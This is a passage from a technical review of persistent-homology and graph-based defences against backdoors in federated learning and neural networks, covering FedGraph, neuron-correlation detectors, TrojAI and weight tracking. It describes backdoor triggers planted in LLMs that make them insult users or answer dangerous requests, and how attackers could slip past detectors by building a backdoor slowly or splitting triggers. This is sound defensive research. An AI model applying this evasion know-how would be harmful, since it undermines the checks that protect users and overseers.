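In the first round, the honest updates are far apart but have identical fingerprints, because an isolated client's fingerprint is always (0, 0, 0). The six honest clients therefore form a cluster, and the four attackers are too few to form another. The second round has the same result, even though the honest clients are all linked to one another. FedGraph can handle both arrangements because it relies on most clients having the same role in the graph. If half the honest clients were linked and the others isolated, the two halves would have different fingerprints.

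All 20 fingerprints have a betweenness of zero because every client is either isolated or linked to its whole group. In Chen and colleagues' tests, however, removing betweenness lowers detection the most, from 95.5% to 84.5%. They suggest that malicious clients often bridge honest groups, which does not happen in either example.

### How well FedGraph detects attackers

Chen and colleagues simulated ten clients, up to four of them malicious, and fine-tuned LLaMA2-7B-Chat, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B. The attackers put triggers into half of their training examples and scaled their updates by a factor of 1.2. The five kinds of trigger included the nonsense word "BadMagic" and the phrase "Current year: 2024". Depending on the task, the backdoor made the model insult the user, refuse a harmless request, answer a dangerous one or misjudge the sentiment of a sentence.

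On average, the server caught 95.5% of malicious updates (the detection accuracy) and wrongly rejected 2.33% of honest ones (the false positive rate). Both figures come from only one task, insults, and one model, LLaMA. Detection ranged from 92.5% to 100% across the five triggers. A run of 20 rounds with four attackers contains only 80 malicious updates, all from the same four clients, so it provides few independent trials.

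On the same task, FLAME caught 15.9% of malicious updates and rejected 49.5% of honest ones. If it had rejected the same number of clients at random, it would have caught about 36% of the malicious ones. We would expect this if the attackers formed the tight core of the cluster that FLAME trusts. FreqFed did almost as badly, catching 23.3% of malicious updates and rejecting 51.7% of honest ones. Chen and colleagues also ran HDBSCAN on the updates themselves, after compressing them with principal component analysis, which keeps the directions of greatest variation. The backdoor still worked on 25% to 78% of triggered inputs, compared with none under FedGraph. A detector that took the densest part of the H0 merge tree to be honest would probably fail in the same way, although the compression may also have contributed to HDBSCAN's failure by removing useful information.

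FedGraph's detection depends on how many attackers there are. With two, the server caught 80% to 90% of malicious updates. With one, it caught only 30% to 40% and rejected about 8% to 14% of honest ones. This is probably because a single attacker has no other attacker to link to, so if the honest clients are also isolated, its fingerprint is the same as theirs. The lone attacker usually did little damage even without a defence, but one trigger still succeeded 37% of the time. With three attackers, the server caught 73% to 80% of malicious updates for four of the triggers, but only 17% for the "Current year: 2024" trigger. That trigger then worked 34% of the time, slightly more than with plain averaging.

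Attack success also varied more than the abstract's figure of below 10% suggests. On LLaMA, FedGraph eliminated the insult backdoor, which had succeeded 44% to 92% of the time under plain averaging. But on the task of answering dangerous requests, the year trigger still worked 21% of the time on LLaMA and 18% on Mistral. On sentiment classification, the models gave the attacker's answer to 29% to 50% of triggered inputs, but did so about as often without the trigger, so the backdoor itself seems to have had little effect.

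The models also predicted text poorly. Chen and colleagues report a perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, of 353 with FedGraph and 255,749 with plain averaging. A working model of this size usually scores in the single or low double digits on ordinary text. FedGraph had by far the best perplexity of the defences they compared, but the experiment provides little evidence about detecting attackers in a federation that trains a good model.

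### Graph features are not persistent homology

The three numbers that Chen and colleagues call topological features describe the topology of a network, meaning which nodes are linked. A cosine similarity above 0.8 is a cosine dissimilarity below 0.2, so their graph is essentially the edges of one Vietoris–Rips complex at the threshold 0.2. The server does not fill in triangles, raise the threshold, or record births or deaths.

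Detection depends on the choice of threshold. When Chen and colleagues lowered the required cosine to 0.7, the detection rate fell to 85% and false positives rose to 8.3%. At 0.9 the figures were 96% and 2%. A graph built with a single threshold also does not record how similar linked clients are. At any threshold below 0.81, clients in a group whose cosines are all 0.81 have as many neighbours as clients in an equally large group whose cosines are all 0.99. The densely linked honest clients in the appendix could therefore be less alike than the attackers. An H0 diagram would distinguish the two groups, because the first would merge at a dissimilarity of 0.19 and the second at 0.01.

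### Which group is closer together

Chen and colleagues start from the premise that honest updates are dispersed, but in their appendix they describe honest clients as a dense, coherent cluster and attackers as peripheral. Other researchers also disagree about whether honest updates are dispersed or clustered.

*FedGrad* (Nguyen, Wong and colleagues, 2023) found that both descriptions can be true at different times. In the first few rounds, honest models differ widely while the poisoned ones resemble each other. As training converges, the honest models become more alike. FedGrad therefore has two filters, both based on the model's last layer, where the influence of each class is easiest to see. The first flags clients whose models lie close to the round's average, on the reasoning that near-identical malicious models pull the average towards themselves. The second, which starts after a set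 number of rounds, splits the clients into two clusters and uses a score like Krum's to decide which one is honest.

In a test on CIFAR-10, where the backdoor used rare natural inputs as triggers, the first filter alone caught 95% of malicious clients and the second caught 68%. Together they caught every malicious client but also flagged 43% of honest ones. A trust score based on past rounds reduced that to 30%, which is still a large loss of honest data.

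Zhang, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Runtime Backdoor Detection for Federated Learning via Representational Dissimilarity Analysis*, report the opposite geometry, with honest models close together and malicious ones scattered at various distances. They compare the models' outputs rather than their weights. The server runs each client's model on 100 clean test examples per class and records how different the outputs are for every pair of examples. Two clients are close if these tables of differences are strongly correlated. The server then computes each client's local outlier factor, which divides the average density around its neighbours by the density around the client itself. A value near 1 is normal, and the usual limit is 1.5. The server removes the clients above the limit and then repeats the calculation, because one attacker can make another look less isolated.

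With ten clients, up to four of them malicious, this method missed no attackers on IID data and 0.6% of them on mildly non-IID data, averaged over five image and text datasets. It wrongly flagged 1.4% and 1.6% of honest clients, respectively. These results strongly support the assumption that honest clients are the dense group, but the method requires clean data on the server.

Ye and colleagues tested both assumptions under more severe conditions, with 25 clients per round, 30% of them malicious, and each attacker inserting only part of the trigger. FLAME and FreqFed, which look for a dense honest majority, worked in most settings on CIFAR-10, but when the classes were split very unevenly among clients (α = 0.1), the backdoor succeeded more than 90% of the time. FoolsGold, which looks for malicious clients that are too similar, also failed when the classes were unevenly split, because the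 attackers' data differed and so their updates did too. So neither assumption is safe when clients hold very different classes. In Chen and colleagues' tests, the clients' data differed mainly in the length of the texts, which may be why the attackers' updates stayed so similar.

### Why the geometry can go either way

Some of the disagreement comes from researchers measuring different things. Models from two honest clients can have quite different weights and still give similar answers on clean test data, so honest clients' updates may be scattered even when their outputs are close together. Even when researchers compare only weights, the clients can be arranged differently in the last layer than in the whole update.

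The strength of the attack also matters. As a simplified calculation, suppose client i's clean data would produce the update hᵢ and the triggered examples would produce the same update b for every attacker. If a share ρ of an attacker's data carries the trigger and the attacker multiplies its update by s, it sends

uᵢ = s · [(1 − ρ) · hᵢ + ρ · b]

The distance between two attackers is then s(1 − ρ) · ‖hᵢ − hⱼ‖. The shared part b cancels out, so it moves the attackers without changing the distance between them. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, ρ was 0.5 and s was 1.2, so attackers would be 0.6 times as far apart as honest clients with similar differences in their data. In the image experiments of Zhang, Xue and colleagues, ρ was 0.2 and attackers trained for ten passes over their data instead of five. If that doubled the length of their updates, they would be 1.6 times as far apart as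 honest clients. Training is not this simple, and Zhang, Xue and colleagues compared outputs rather than updates, but ordinary differences in the attack could clearly change whether attackers or honest clients are closer together.

An H0 detector therefore depends on an assumption about how the clients are arranged. Suppose six honest clients out of ten form a chain with neighbors 0.1 apart, while four attackers are scattered so that each joins the rest at distance 1. The H0 deaths are five at 0.1 and four at 1, and the long bars correspond to the attackers. In another round, the four attackers lie 0.1 apart, three honest clients with similar data form a second tight group, and the other three honest clients are scattered. The tight groups contribute three and two deaths at 0.1, and joining the five pieces contributes four at 1. The diagram is the same, but most of the long bars now correspond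 to honest clients.

The merge tree does distinguish the two rounds, since it shows one group of six in the first and groups of four and three in the second, but it does not show which clients are malicious. A common approach is to trust the largest group. *Byzantine-robust Federated Learning through Spatial-temporal Analysis of Local Model Updates* (2021), for example, splits the clients into two clusters by cosine similarity and treats the larger one as honest, unless the two are similar enough to accept both. Trusting the largest tight group selects the six honest clients in the first round but the four attackers in the second.

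## Looking for a backdoor in the neurons of one submitted model

Comparing clients requires an assumption about which group is honest. The server could avoid that assumption by examining each submitted model separately for signs of a backdoor. In 2021, Zheng and colleagues proposed a way to do this that treats each neuron as a point. They designed it for someone who receives a finished network from an untrusted source and has only a few clean inputs, so their experiments don't involve federated learning.

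### From activations to a diagram

A neuron turns the numbers it receives from earlier neurons into a single number, its activation. Neurons are arranged in layers, with shallow layers near the input and deep layers near the output. The method has six steps:

1. Feed a set of probe inputs through the network and record each neuron's activation on each input. With n probes, every neuron has a list of n numbers.
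2. Compute the correlation ρ between the lists of every two neurons. It is 1 if they rise and fall together, 0 if they have no linear relation and −1 if one rises exactly as the other falls.
3. Set the dissimilarity between the two neurons to 1 − ρ, which lies between 0 and 2.
4. Build the Vietoris–Rips filtration on the neurons, up to triangles, and compute the H0 and H1 diagrams.
5. Summarise the diagrams in 12 descriptors.
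6. Train a small neural network on the descriptors of models already known to be clean or backdoored, and use it to classify new models.

The descriptors include maximum persistence, the average death and the average midpoint of the bars. Zheng and colleagues refer to an appendix for the full list, but the appendix does not contain it.

Because the method measures closeness by correlation, two neurons can be close together even if they are many layers apart and have no direct connection. Zheng and colleagues take this idea from a saying in neuroscience, "Neurons that fire together wire together". The method can also compare networks of different sizes.

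### A network small enough to check by hand

Zheng and colleagues construct two tiny networks, one clean and one backdoored, to show that a backdoor can create a loop. The inputs fall into four groups at the corners of a square. The clean network only has to tell left from right. The trigger moves an input from the bottom of the square to the top, and the attacker wants the two labels swapped whenever the trigger is present. The backdoored network therefore has to tell top from bottom as well as left from right.

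Both networks have two hidden layers of four neurons, and each neuron outputs 0 or 1. In the backdoored network, the neurons respond to the four groups as follows.

| Layer | Neuron | Bottom left | Bottom right | Top left | Top right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Left | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | Right | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | Bottom | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | Top | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | Left and bottom | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
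| 2 | Right and bottom | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | Left and top | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | Right and top | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Each neuron in layer 2 has a correlation of 0.58 with each of the two layer-1 neurons it depends on, so their dissimilarity is 0.42. At threshold 0.42, eight edges appear and form a ring through all eight neurons. At threshold 1, edges such as the one from Left to Top cut off the corners of the ring but leave its middle open. At 1.33, the layer-2 neurons connect to one another and the ring fills in. The H1 diagram therefore has one loop, born at 0.42 and dying at 1.33.

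In the clean network, every neuron is a copy of either Left or Right. All dissimilarities are 0 or 2, so there is no loop.

### What the two theorems establish

The first theorem states that the bottleneck distance between the H1 diagrams of these two networks is at least 0.9. However, 0.9 is roughly the persistence of the loop, and matching the loop to the diagonal counts only half of that. By Zheng and colleagues' definition, the distance is therefore about 0.46, which is still a clear difference.

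The theorem shows only that such a pair exists. Zheng and colleagues chose the weights by hand, and training might produce other networks that give the same answers without forming the loop. In the published version, they call the result a proposition and note that the example need not resemble real backdoored data. Every edge of the ring joins neighbouring layers, so the example also lacks the short cut from shallow to deep layers that they later claim to find in real networks. The loop can also occur without an attack, because if an honest task required the same four labels, the same network would be a correct classifier with the same loop.

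The example also shows that detection depends heavily on the probes. If the inspector has only clean inputs, the two top groups are missing. Four of the eight neurons then never change, so their correlations are undefined. The other four are copies of Left or Right, exactly as in the clean network. The loop disappears, although the backdoor is still there.

The second theorem says how many probes are enough for a reliable diagram. For N networks with at most m neurons each, all the diagrams are within ε of their true versions, with probability at least 1 − δ, if the number of probes for each network is at least

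16R⁶ · (ln N + 2 ln m + ln(1/δ)) / (r⁴ε²)

Here R is an upper limit on the product of two activations, and r is a lower limit on a neuron's average squared activation. If R and r are both 1, and there are 140 networks and 1,496 neurons (the number of neurons Zheng and colleagues used when timing their software), an error of at most 0.1 with 95% confidence requires about 36,000 probes. Rarely active neurons make r smaller, and halving r multiplies the number of probes by 16.

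The "true" diagram in this theorem is the one that unlimited probes from the same source would give. With enough independent probes, the theorem therefore rules out sampling error as the explanation for a large difference between two networks. It does not show that backdoored networks generally differ from clean ones, and it does not cover the practical version of the detector, which makes its probes by altering a few clean images.

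### Short cuts in trained networks

Zheng and colleagues looked for a difference in realistic networks by training 70 ResNet18 image classifiers on clean MNIST digits and another 70 on digits that included triggered examples. The two groups were about equally accurate on clean images. The probes came from the poisoned dataset, so they included triggered images, which a real inspector would not have.

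Two descriptors differed significantly between the groups at the 99% level. The average H0 death was lower in backdoored networks, so their neurons merged into one piece at lower thresholds. The longest-lived loop also lasted longer in backdoored networks. Zheng and colleagues suggest that a backdoored network uses spare capacity to learn the trigger, which makes more neurons active and therefore correlated.

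They also traced the longest-lived loops to individual neurons. In backdoored networks, these loops often contained an edge linking a shallow layer to a deep one. They call such an edge a short cut. They reason that a trigger is usually a small local pattern, which shallow neurons can detect. The network's output depends on that pattern, so the activations of some deep neurons should closely follow those of the shallow neurons that detect it.

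The evidence for this explanation is weaker than the evidence that the diagrams differ. For each network, Zheng and colleagues took the 500 most persistent loops, found the edge in each that crossed the most layers, and averaged the number of layers crossed. The average was higher in backdoored networks (p = 0.017), but the supplement reports that only about 10 of the 70 had short cuts that were clearly long. A similar comparison of the edges that end H0 bars gave a stronger result (p < 0.001). Single-linkage clustering also finds those edges, so the best evidence for links across layers does not depend on loops.

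A detector can't use triggered probes, so Zheng and colleagues instead take a clean image, change the value of a pixel or small patch, and repeat this many times. The correlations then show which neurons respond together to small local disturbances. With these probes, both descriptors still differed significantly between clean and backdoored networks. The method works best if the trigger is also a small local pattern, because changing one pixel does little to imitate a photo filter applied to the whole image, or a natural feature such as the racing stripe in Bagdasaryan and colleagues' attack.

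### How well the detector worked

For the detection tests, Zheng and colleagues trained four sets of 120 to 140 networks, half of them backdoored. The attacker put a small trigger shaped like a reversed lambda in a corner of some images of one class and relabelled them as another. In each of five repetitions, the researchers trained the detector on 80% of the networks and tested it on the rest.

They also used public models from the first round of TrojAI, a US government programme on detecting backdoors. Those models classify artificial traffic signs, and their triggers are random polygons. The table gives the AUC, the probability that a detector ranks a randomly chosen backdoored model above a randomly chosen clean one (0.5 for guessing).

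| Models | Topological detector | Correlation summary | Best of three other detectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet5, MNIST | 0.89 | 0.62 | 0.54 |
| ResNet18, MNIST | 0.97 | 0.55 | 0.71 |
| ResNet18, CIFAR-10 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.63 |
| DenseNet121, CIFAR-10 | 0.93 | 0.66 | 0.60 |
| ResNet, TrojAI | 0.87 | not reported | 0.62 |
| DenseNet, TrojAI | 0.69 | not reported | 0.63 |

The results on the first four sets are strong, but the conditions were favourable. Each test set had only 24 to 28 networks, and the detector was trained on the same kind of attack it was tested on. Its scores fell on the more varied TrojAI triggers. It classified 62% of the DenseNet models correctly, compared with 63% for the best rival. Zheng and colleagues left out the third TrojAI architecture, InceptionV3.

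The correlation summary is the most informative comparison because it uses the same correlations without topology. Zheng and colleagues conclude from its lower scores that inspecting the correlation matrix directly does not reveal the short cuts. But the classifier in this comparison received only eight numbers describing the matrix: the five largest singular values, which describe broad patterns shared by many neurons, and the overall size of the matrix after each of three cut-offs. A few strong links between distant layers could have almost no effect on these numbers.

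A better test would give the classifier simple measures of the links themselves, such as the average edge length of the minimum spanning tree, which equals the average H0 death, and the average correlation between shallow and deep neurons. The published scores are for all 12 descriptors together, so they do not show how much the loops contribute. The experiments support using correlations between neurons to find backdoors, but they don't show whether persistent homology is the best way to summarise them.

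### TrojAI after the first round

TrojAI ran from 2020 under IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community. Teams submitted detectors to a server that tested them on hidden models. The programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), concludes that researchers settled on two approaches. Weight analysis looks for statistical anomalies in a model's weights, without running the model. Trigger inversion searches for an input pattern that activates the backdoor, and was arguably the more successful approach.

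The search for loops among neurons is neither of these. Reese and colleagues describe it briefly, without giving a score, and suggest that it could work beyond image classifiers. Their table lists trigger-inversion results by team, not by method. The team whose work included the neuron method reached an AUC of 0.88 to 0.93 in the next three image rounds, but the table doesn't show whether that method contributed.

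The same team had more recorded success with a different use of topology. In *Trigger Hunting with a Topological Prior for Trojan Detection*, Hu, Lin and colleagues (2021) reconstruct possible triggers and use persistent homology to favour candidates with few connected pieces. This narrows the search because many real triggers are compact patches. Reese and colleagues report that the method significantly outperformed other published work on the first and fourth rounds, and that removing the topological part made it worse. The method applies topology to the pixels of a candidate trigger, so its success is little evidence about loops among neurons.

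The programme found that detectors that learn from example models easily overfit to those models. Many coped with changes in architecture or source data but were very sensitive to the learning rate, the number of training passes, the model's accuracy and the kind of trigger. Later rounds provided fewer examples, sometimes just one clean and one backdoored model. Most teams adapted, but Zheng and colleagues' classifier learned from about 100 labelled networks.

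Clean models caused false alarms too. A classifier may learn to recognise cows by the grass around them. Grass then works much like a trigger, even though no attacker created it. Reese and colleagues call such weaknesses "natural Trojans". An honest federated client whose photographs of cows all show them on grass could submit a model with this problem.

### From a finished network to a federated round

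Ma and Gao's 2023 paper in *Computers & Security* seems closest to using such a detector in federated learning. Its index entry also lists "service provider" as a keyword, which would fit a server that screens clients' models with a classifier. But the entry has no abstract and gives no descriptors, datasets, attacks or detection rates, so it provides no evidence of how well the screening works, or even that the points are neurons.

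Adapting Zheng and colleagues' method would require the server to run each client's model on probe inputs. *Defending the Edge* (2025) proposes a non-topological defence in which the server keeps a small dataset for this purpose, which need not overlap with the clients' data. The server reads activations from the layer just before the final classification, but finding a short cut would also require activations from shallow layers. Zhang, Xue and colleagues also rely on clean data at the server to compare model outputs.

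*CrowdGuard* (2022) gets its probes from the clients instead. A validating client runs its own data through the global model and all the submitted models, measures how much their outputs differ at each layer, and votes on which models look poisoned. The clients have realistic data that the server lacks, but they have to process one another's models, and an attacker may be among the voters. Alipourjeddi and Miri need no probes because they use the model's weights.

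The server would need less data if it altered a few clean images, as Zheng and colleagues do. But the text in a keyboard app has no obvious equivalent of changing one pixel. Replacing a word can alter the meaning of the whole sentence, and most random replacements would be nothing like the attacker's trigger phrase.

### Where the labelled examples would come from

The classifier also needs models that are known to be clean or backdoored, and the server cannot label the clients' submissions. The server could make its own examples by copying the current global model and training some copies on clean data and others on data with triggers. Each copy would need only as much training as a client does in one round, so this would take less computation than training 100 networks from scratch.

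The server would still have to guess the attacker's trigger and method, and to imitate the variety among honest clients. If all its clean examples came from balanced data, the classifier might flag an honest client that has photographs of only two classes. Because the global model keeps changing, examples from round 10 might no longer be useful in round 200.

The server could instead compute the 12 descriptors for every submitted model and look for outliers among the clients. This requires no labelled examples, but it again relies on most clients being honest and their models resembling one another, an assumption that inspecting each model separately was supposed to avoid.

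### Models that are still in training

Zheng and colleagues tested fully trained networks with strong backdoors. On MNIST, every backdoored network had to classify at least 97% of clean images correctly and assign the attacker's chosen label to at least 95% of images with the trigger. For CIFAR-10, the minimums were 80% and 87%. Models from the early rounds of federated learning may be far less accurate, and a new backdoor may work only occasionally. Correlations between neurons in such models may reflect the random starting weights more than anything the model has learned.

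TrojAI tested other detectors on weaker backdoors, with mixed results. In a question-answering round, Reese and colleagues ran every submitted detector on models whose backdoors mostly scored between 0.1 and 0.4 on triggered inputs, compared with more than 0.75 in the original test. The median detector's AUC fell by less than 0.05. In a round on large language models, the four best detectors had a perfect AUC on strong backdoors, but their scores varied widely on weaker ones, and the worst did about as well as guessing, though only 12 models had weak backdoors. Neither test shows how the neuron method would perform.

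In federated learning, all the clients in a round start from the same global model, so the server has a reference for each submission. In TrojAI, detection was significantly easier when all the models had been fine-tuned from a single known source, because teams could examine what had changed. A federated server could compare each submitted model's neuron diagram with the global model's on the same probes and look for new loops or shortcuts. It could also compare individual neurons, because normal training keeps them in the same order.

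But by the stability theorem, small changes in the correlations produce only small changes in the diagram. The server can catch an attacker this way only if the backdoor changes the correlations more than ordinary training on unusual data does.

### A backdoor built up over many rounds

An attacker can exploit this by building the backdoor slowly. Suppose a short cut between two neurons begins with a dissimilarity of 1, and the attacker's contributions lower it by 0.02 per round. If honest training changes dissimilarities by up to 0.05 per round, the attacker's change never stands out in a comparison with the current global model. After 40 rounds, the dissimilarity is 0.2 and the two neurons are strongly correlated.

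The server could instead raise an alarm whenever a model has a short cut below 0.5, regardless of how much it changed in the latest round. In this example, the global model reaches that level after 25 rounds. But every client then starts from a model that already contains the short cut, and honest clients will usually send much of it back. The server would correctly detect a backdoor but would flag nearly every client, and rejecting that round's updates would not remove the backdoor the global model had already learned.

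Several attackers can also split the trigger within a round, each training on a different part, as in the attacks that Ye and colleagues tested. Each submitted model may then respond only weakly to one part, and the complete backdoor appears only after the server averages the models. Inspecting the global model after averaging could reveal the backdoor, but it would not identify the clients responsible.

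## Tracking the weights of the global model from round to round

The server can also examine the global model it gets by averaging the submissions, rather than the individual submissions. Alipourjeddi and Miri do this with persistent homology. After every round, they flatten the global model's weights into a point cloud, compute its Vietoris–Rips persistence diagram and measure the bottleneck distance to the previous round's diagram. If the distance exceeds 0.05, they count the round as an attack. They expect tampering to change the shape of the weights more than an ordinary round of training does.

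This method needs no labelled examples of backdoored models. However, it cannot be used to identify a malicious client, because averaging has already mixed the updates.

### The server as the attacker

In the experiments, the server adds random noise to the averaged weights in every fifth round and sends the noisy model to the clients. Alipourjeddi and Miri call this global model poisoning. No client sends a poisoned update, so the results don't show whether the method can detect one.

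Such an update would be harder to see in the global model because averaging dilutes it. If ten clients have equal weight and one of them changes an entry of its update by 0.2, the corresponding weight in the global model moves by only 0.02. Scaling up the whole update would offset the dilution but would also make the update's norm conspicuously large.

It is also unclear who would run the detector. Alipourjeddi and Miri describe it as server-side detection, but a malicious server could ignore the alarm, or compute the diagram before adding the noise. Running the detector on the server makes sense only if the attacker controls the averaging but not the monitoring, as an intruder might.

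The clients could run it instead, since they receive the global model. But in a large federation each client takes part only occasionally, so it would compare models many rounds apart. Honest training could change the weights a lot between them, and a limit meant for consecutive rounds would cause false alarms. The server may also add noise as a defence, as FLAME does, rather than as an attack.

Cryptography offers a more direct check on a dishonest server. In *End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning* (Lesaignoux, Mármol Campos and colleagues, 2026), each client publishes a commitment, which fixes its weights without revealing them. The server must then prove that it applied the agreed rule, including the exclusion of outliers, to exactly those weights. It could not produce a valid proof if it added any noise afterwards. Generating and checking the proofs took minutes at the scale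 tested.

*Verifiability and Privacy in Federated Learning through Context-Hiding Multi-Key Homomorphic Authenticators* (Bottoni, Zizzo and Braghino, 2025) lets clients check the server's computation while individual updates stay hidden. *Verifiable Secure Aggregation via Dual Servers with Linear Tags in Federated Learning* (2026) uses short verification tags for a similar purpose, and mentions that a dishonest server could add backdoors. None of these checks requires deciding how large a change is suspicious. But they only establish that the server followed its rule, so a poisoned update that the rule accepts still enters the model.

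### The reported detection rates

Alipourjeddi and Miri trained models with FedAvg and ten clients per round on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and a synthetic dataset of 1,000 points. They split the data among the clients by class, making it non-IID. The table shows the detection rate followed by the false positive rate for each noise level.

| Noise | Rounds | Synthetic | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
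| None | 20 | 0.00 / 0.00 | 0.60 / 0.02 | 0.55 / 0.10 |
| None | 50 | 0.00 / 0.00 | 0.70 / 0.01 | 0.80 / 0.05 |
| None | 100 | 0.00 / 0.0125 | 0.75 / 0.00 | 0.60 / 0.08 |
| 0.05 | 20 | 0.75 / 0.0625 | 0.75 / 0.05 | 0.65 / 0.15 |
| 0.05 | 50 | 0.8 / 0.05 | 0.80 / 0.05 | 0.85 / 0.1 |
| 0.05 | 100 | 0.65 / 0.0 | 0.80 / 0.05 | 0.70 / 0.12 |
| 0.1 | 20 | 1.00 / 0.0625 | 1.0 / 0.0 | 0.75 / 0.18 |
| 0.1 | 50 | 0.6 / 0.0 | 0.85 / 0.1 | incomplete / 0.00 |
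| 0.1 | 100 | 0.75 / 0.00 | 0.90 / 0.05 | 0.85 / 0.14 |
| 0.5 | 20 | 1.00 / 0.0625 | 0.95 / 0.15 | 0.85 / 0.22 |
| 0.5 | 50 | 1.00 / 0.1 | 0.95 / 0.05 | 0.00 / 0.00 |
| 0.5 | 100 | 1.00 / 0.0875 | 1.0 / 0.0675 | 0.95 / 0.15 |

The most serious problem is in the rows without noise, where the detection rates for MNIST and CIFAR-10 range from 0.55 to 0.80 even though there is no attack to detect. If these rates are the share of flagged rounds among every fifth round, they should be close to the false alarm rates, because the server added nothing in those rounds and they were like any others. But for MNIST over 20 rounds, the detection rate is 0.60 and the false alarm rate is 0.02. The detection rate also can't be the share of all rounds that the detector classified correctly, because 60% correct would mean 40% false alarms.

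There are also very few attacks. A run of 20 rounds has four, so the detection rate in a single run can only be 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1. The synthetic results fit this, but rates such as 0.95 and 0.65 do not. Averaging over five runs could produce them, but Alipourjeddi and Miri do not mention repeated runs. Even the perfect score for MNIST at noise level 0.1 is weak evidence if it comes from one run, since a detector that catches half the attacks would catch all four in one run out of 16.

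For CIFAR-10 over 50 rounds, the detection rate at noise level 0.1 is printed as "0." with no further digits, and both rates at 0.5 are zero. Alipourjeddi and Miri suggest instability or peculiarities of the data as the cause. They write that detection on synthetic data was perfect at noise levels 0.1 and 0.5 for every number of rounds, but their table lists rates at 0.1 of 0.6 for 50 rounds and 0.75 for 100.

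At a noise level of 0.05, both image classifiers kept working without significant loss of performance. At 0.5, they diverged completely, so anyone watching the training loss would notice the attack without a detector. The most useful test is therefore 0.1, which slightly degraded the MNIST model and moderately degraded the CIFAR-10 model. For CIFAR-10 over 20 rounds, the reported rates at 0.1 correspond to three detected attacks and about three false alarms.

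Alipourjeddi and Miri do not compare their method with a simpler detector, such as one that measures how far the global model has moved since the previous round. They report no results for evenly split data, so their experiments don't show how non-IID data affects detection. They also don't explain how they chose the limit of 0.05. If they chose it after seeing the same runs, the detection rates will be too high.

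### If every weight is a point on a line

Alipourjeddi and Miri write that they flatten the weight matrices "into a high-dimensional point cloud", but do not specify what the points are. Flattening normally turns a matrix into one long list of numbers. If the whole list is a single point, the cloud has only that point, and its persistence diagram never changes. If each number is a point, the cloud has only one dimension.

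Points on a line can't form a loop at any threshold t. All the points joined to the leftmost point lie within t to its right, so they are also within t of one another, and the complex fills in every triangle among them. Removing the leftmost point therefore neither opens nor closes a loop, and the same is true of each point after it until none are left. Bauer and Roll (2021), in *Gromov Hyperbolicity, Geodesic Defect, and Apparent Pairs in Vietoris–Rips Filtrations*, prove the more general result that distances measured along a tree, of which a line of points is the simplest kind, produce no loops or higher-dimensional holes.

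That leaves H0, whose finite deaths are the gaps between neighbouring values in the sorted list. Suppose a tiny model has weights −0.3, −0.1, 0, 0.1 and 0.4. The H0 deaths are then 0.2, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.3. If noise changes the weights to −0.3, −0.12, 0.02, 0.1 and 0.52, the deaths become 0.18, 0.14, 0.08 and 0.42. The largest shift in the best matching is from 0.3 to 0.42, so the bottleneck distance is 0.12 and the detector raises an alarm.

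The diagram does not record which weight has which value. It stays the same if any two weights swap values or if every weight changes sign. Shuffling all the weights of a trained model would normally destroy what it had learned, but this detector would measure a distance of zero.

In a large model, the alarm depends on very few weights. Matching a bar to the diagonal takes a shift of only half its length, so the alarm can go off only if some gap is longer than 0.1 in one of the two rounds. Suppose a model has 1,663,370 weights between −1 and 1. The average gap is then about one millionth, and fewer than 20 gaps can be longer than 0.1. Gaps this long will usually be next to the few most extreme weights.

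Even strong noise could go undetected. If the weights follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.05 and the server adds independent normal noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, the gap between the two largest weights averages only about 0.02. Alarms would be rare, even though the noise has twice the standard deviation of the weights. Trained models may have more outlying weights than a normal distribution would produce, which would make alarms more likely both in rounds with added noise and in honest rounds.

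The stability theorem of Chazal and colleagues gives another limit. The bottleneck distance can exceed 0.05 only if at least one weight moves by more than 0.025. Every weight in the example could therefore move by 0.025, and the model as a whole by a distance of about 32, without raising an alarm.

### If every row of weights is a point

Alternatively, each point could be one row of a weight matrix, which holds all the incoming weights of one neuron. A layer with 200 neurons and 784 inputs then gives a cloud of 200 points in 784 dimensions, which can contain loops.

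Noise has a much larger effect on this cloud. If the weights behave as if they were independent with standard deviation σ, two rows of d weights are about σ√(2d) apart, or about 1.98 for σ = 0.05 and d = 784. Adding independent noise with the same standard deviation doubles the variance and increases the distance to about 2.80. The H0 deaths would shift by roughly 0.8, which is 16 times the alarm level.

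The same limit of 0.05 would therefore be very insensitive for weights on a line and perhaps too sensitive for rows. Unless we know which cloud Alipourjeddi and Miri used, we can't tell what their limit means or reproduce their results. They leave higher-dimensional homology for future work, which suggests that they relied mainly on simple features but doesn't establish which cloud they used.

### Neural persistence

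A better-defined way to compute persistent homology from weights is to use the connections between neurons. Rieck, Togninalli and colleagues (2018), in *Neural Persistence*, developed such a measure to describe how complex a network's structure has become during training. They did not design it to detect attacks. It treats each fully connected layer as a graph, with neurons as nodes and weights as edges, and works as follows:

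1. Take the absolute value of every weight and divide it by the largest absolute weight in the network. The scaled weights w′ lie between 0 and 1.
2. Start with all the neurons of the layer and its inputs as separate pieces, and add the edges from strongest to weakest.
3. Whenever an edge joins two pieces, record a bar that starts at 1 and ends at that edge's w′.
4. Combine the lengths of the bars into one number:

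NP = (Σ (1 − w′)ᵖ)^(1/p), usually with p = 2

Rieck and colleagues then divide the result by its largest possible value to make layers of different sizes comparable, and average over the layers. The filtration contains no triangles, and they record only H0. The edges that end bars form a maximum spanning tree, the counterpart of the minimum spanning tree in distance-based clustering.

For example, a layer might connect the inputs A and B to the outputs C, D and E, with four of its six scaled weights equal to 1 and the other two equal to 0.2. If the strong weights connect both inputs to C and D, these four neurons join at a threshold of 1, but E joins only at 0.2. The only bar with nonzero length runs from 1 to 0.2, so the neural persistence before scaling by layer size is 0.8. If the strong weights instead connect A to all three outputs and B to C, all five neurons join at 1 and the neural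 persistence is 0. Neural persistence can therefore differ between two layers that have the same sorted list of weights.

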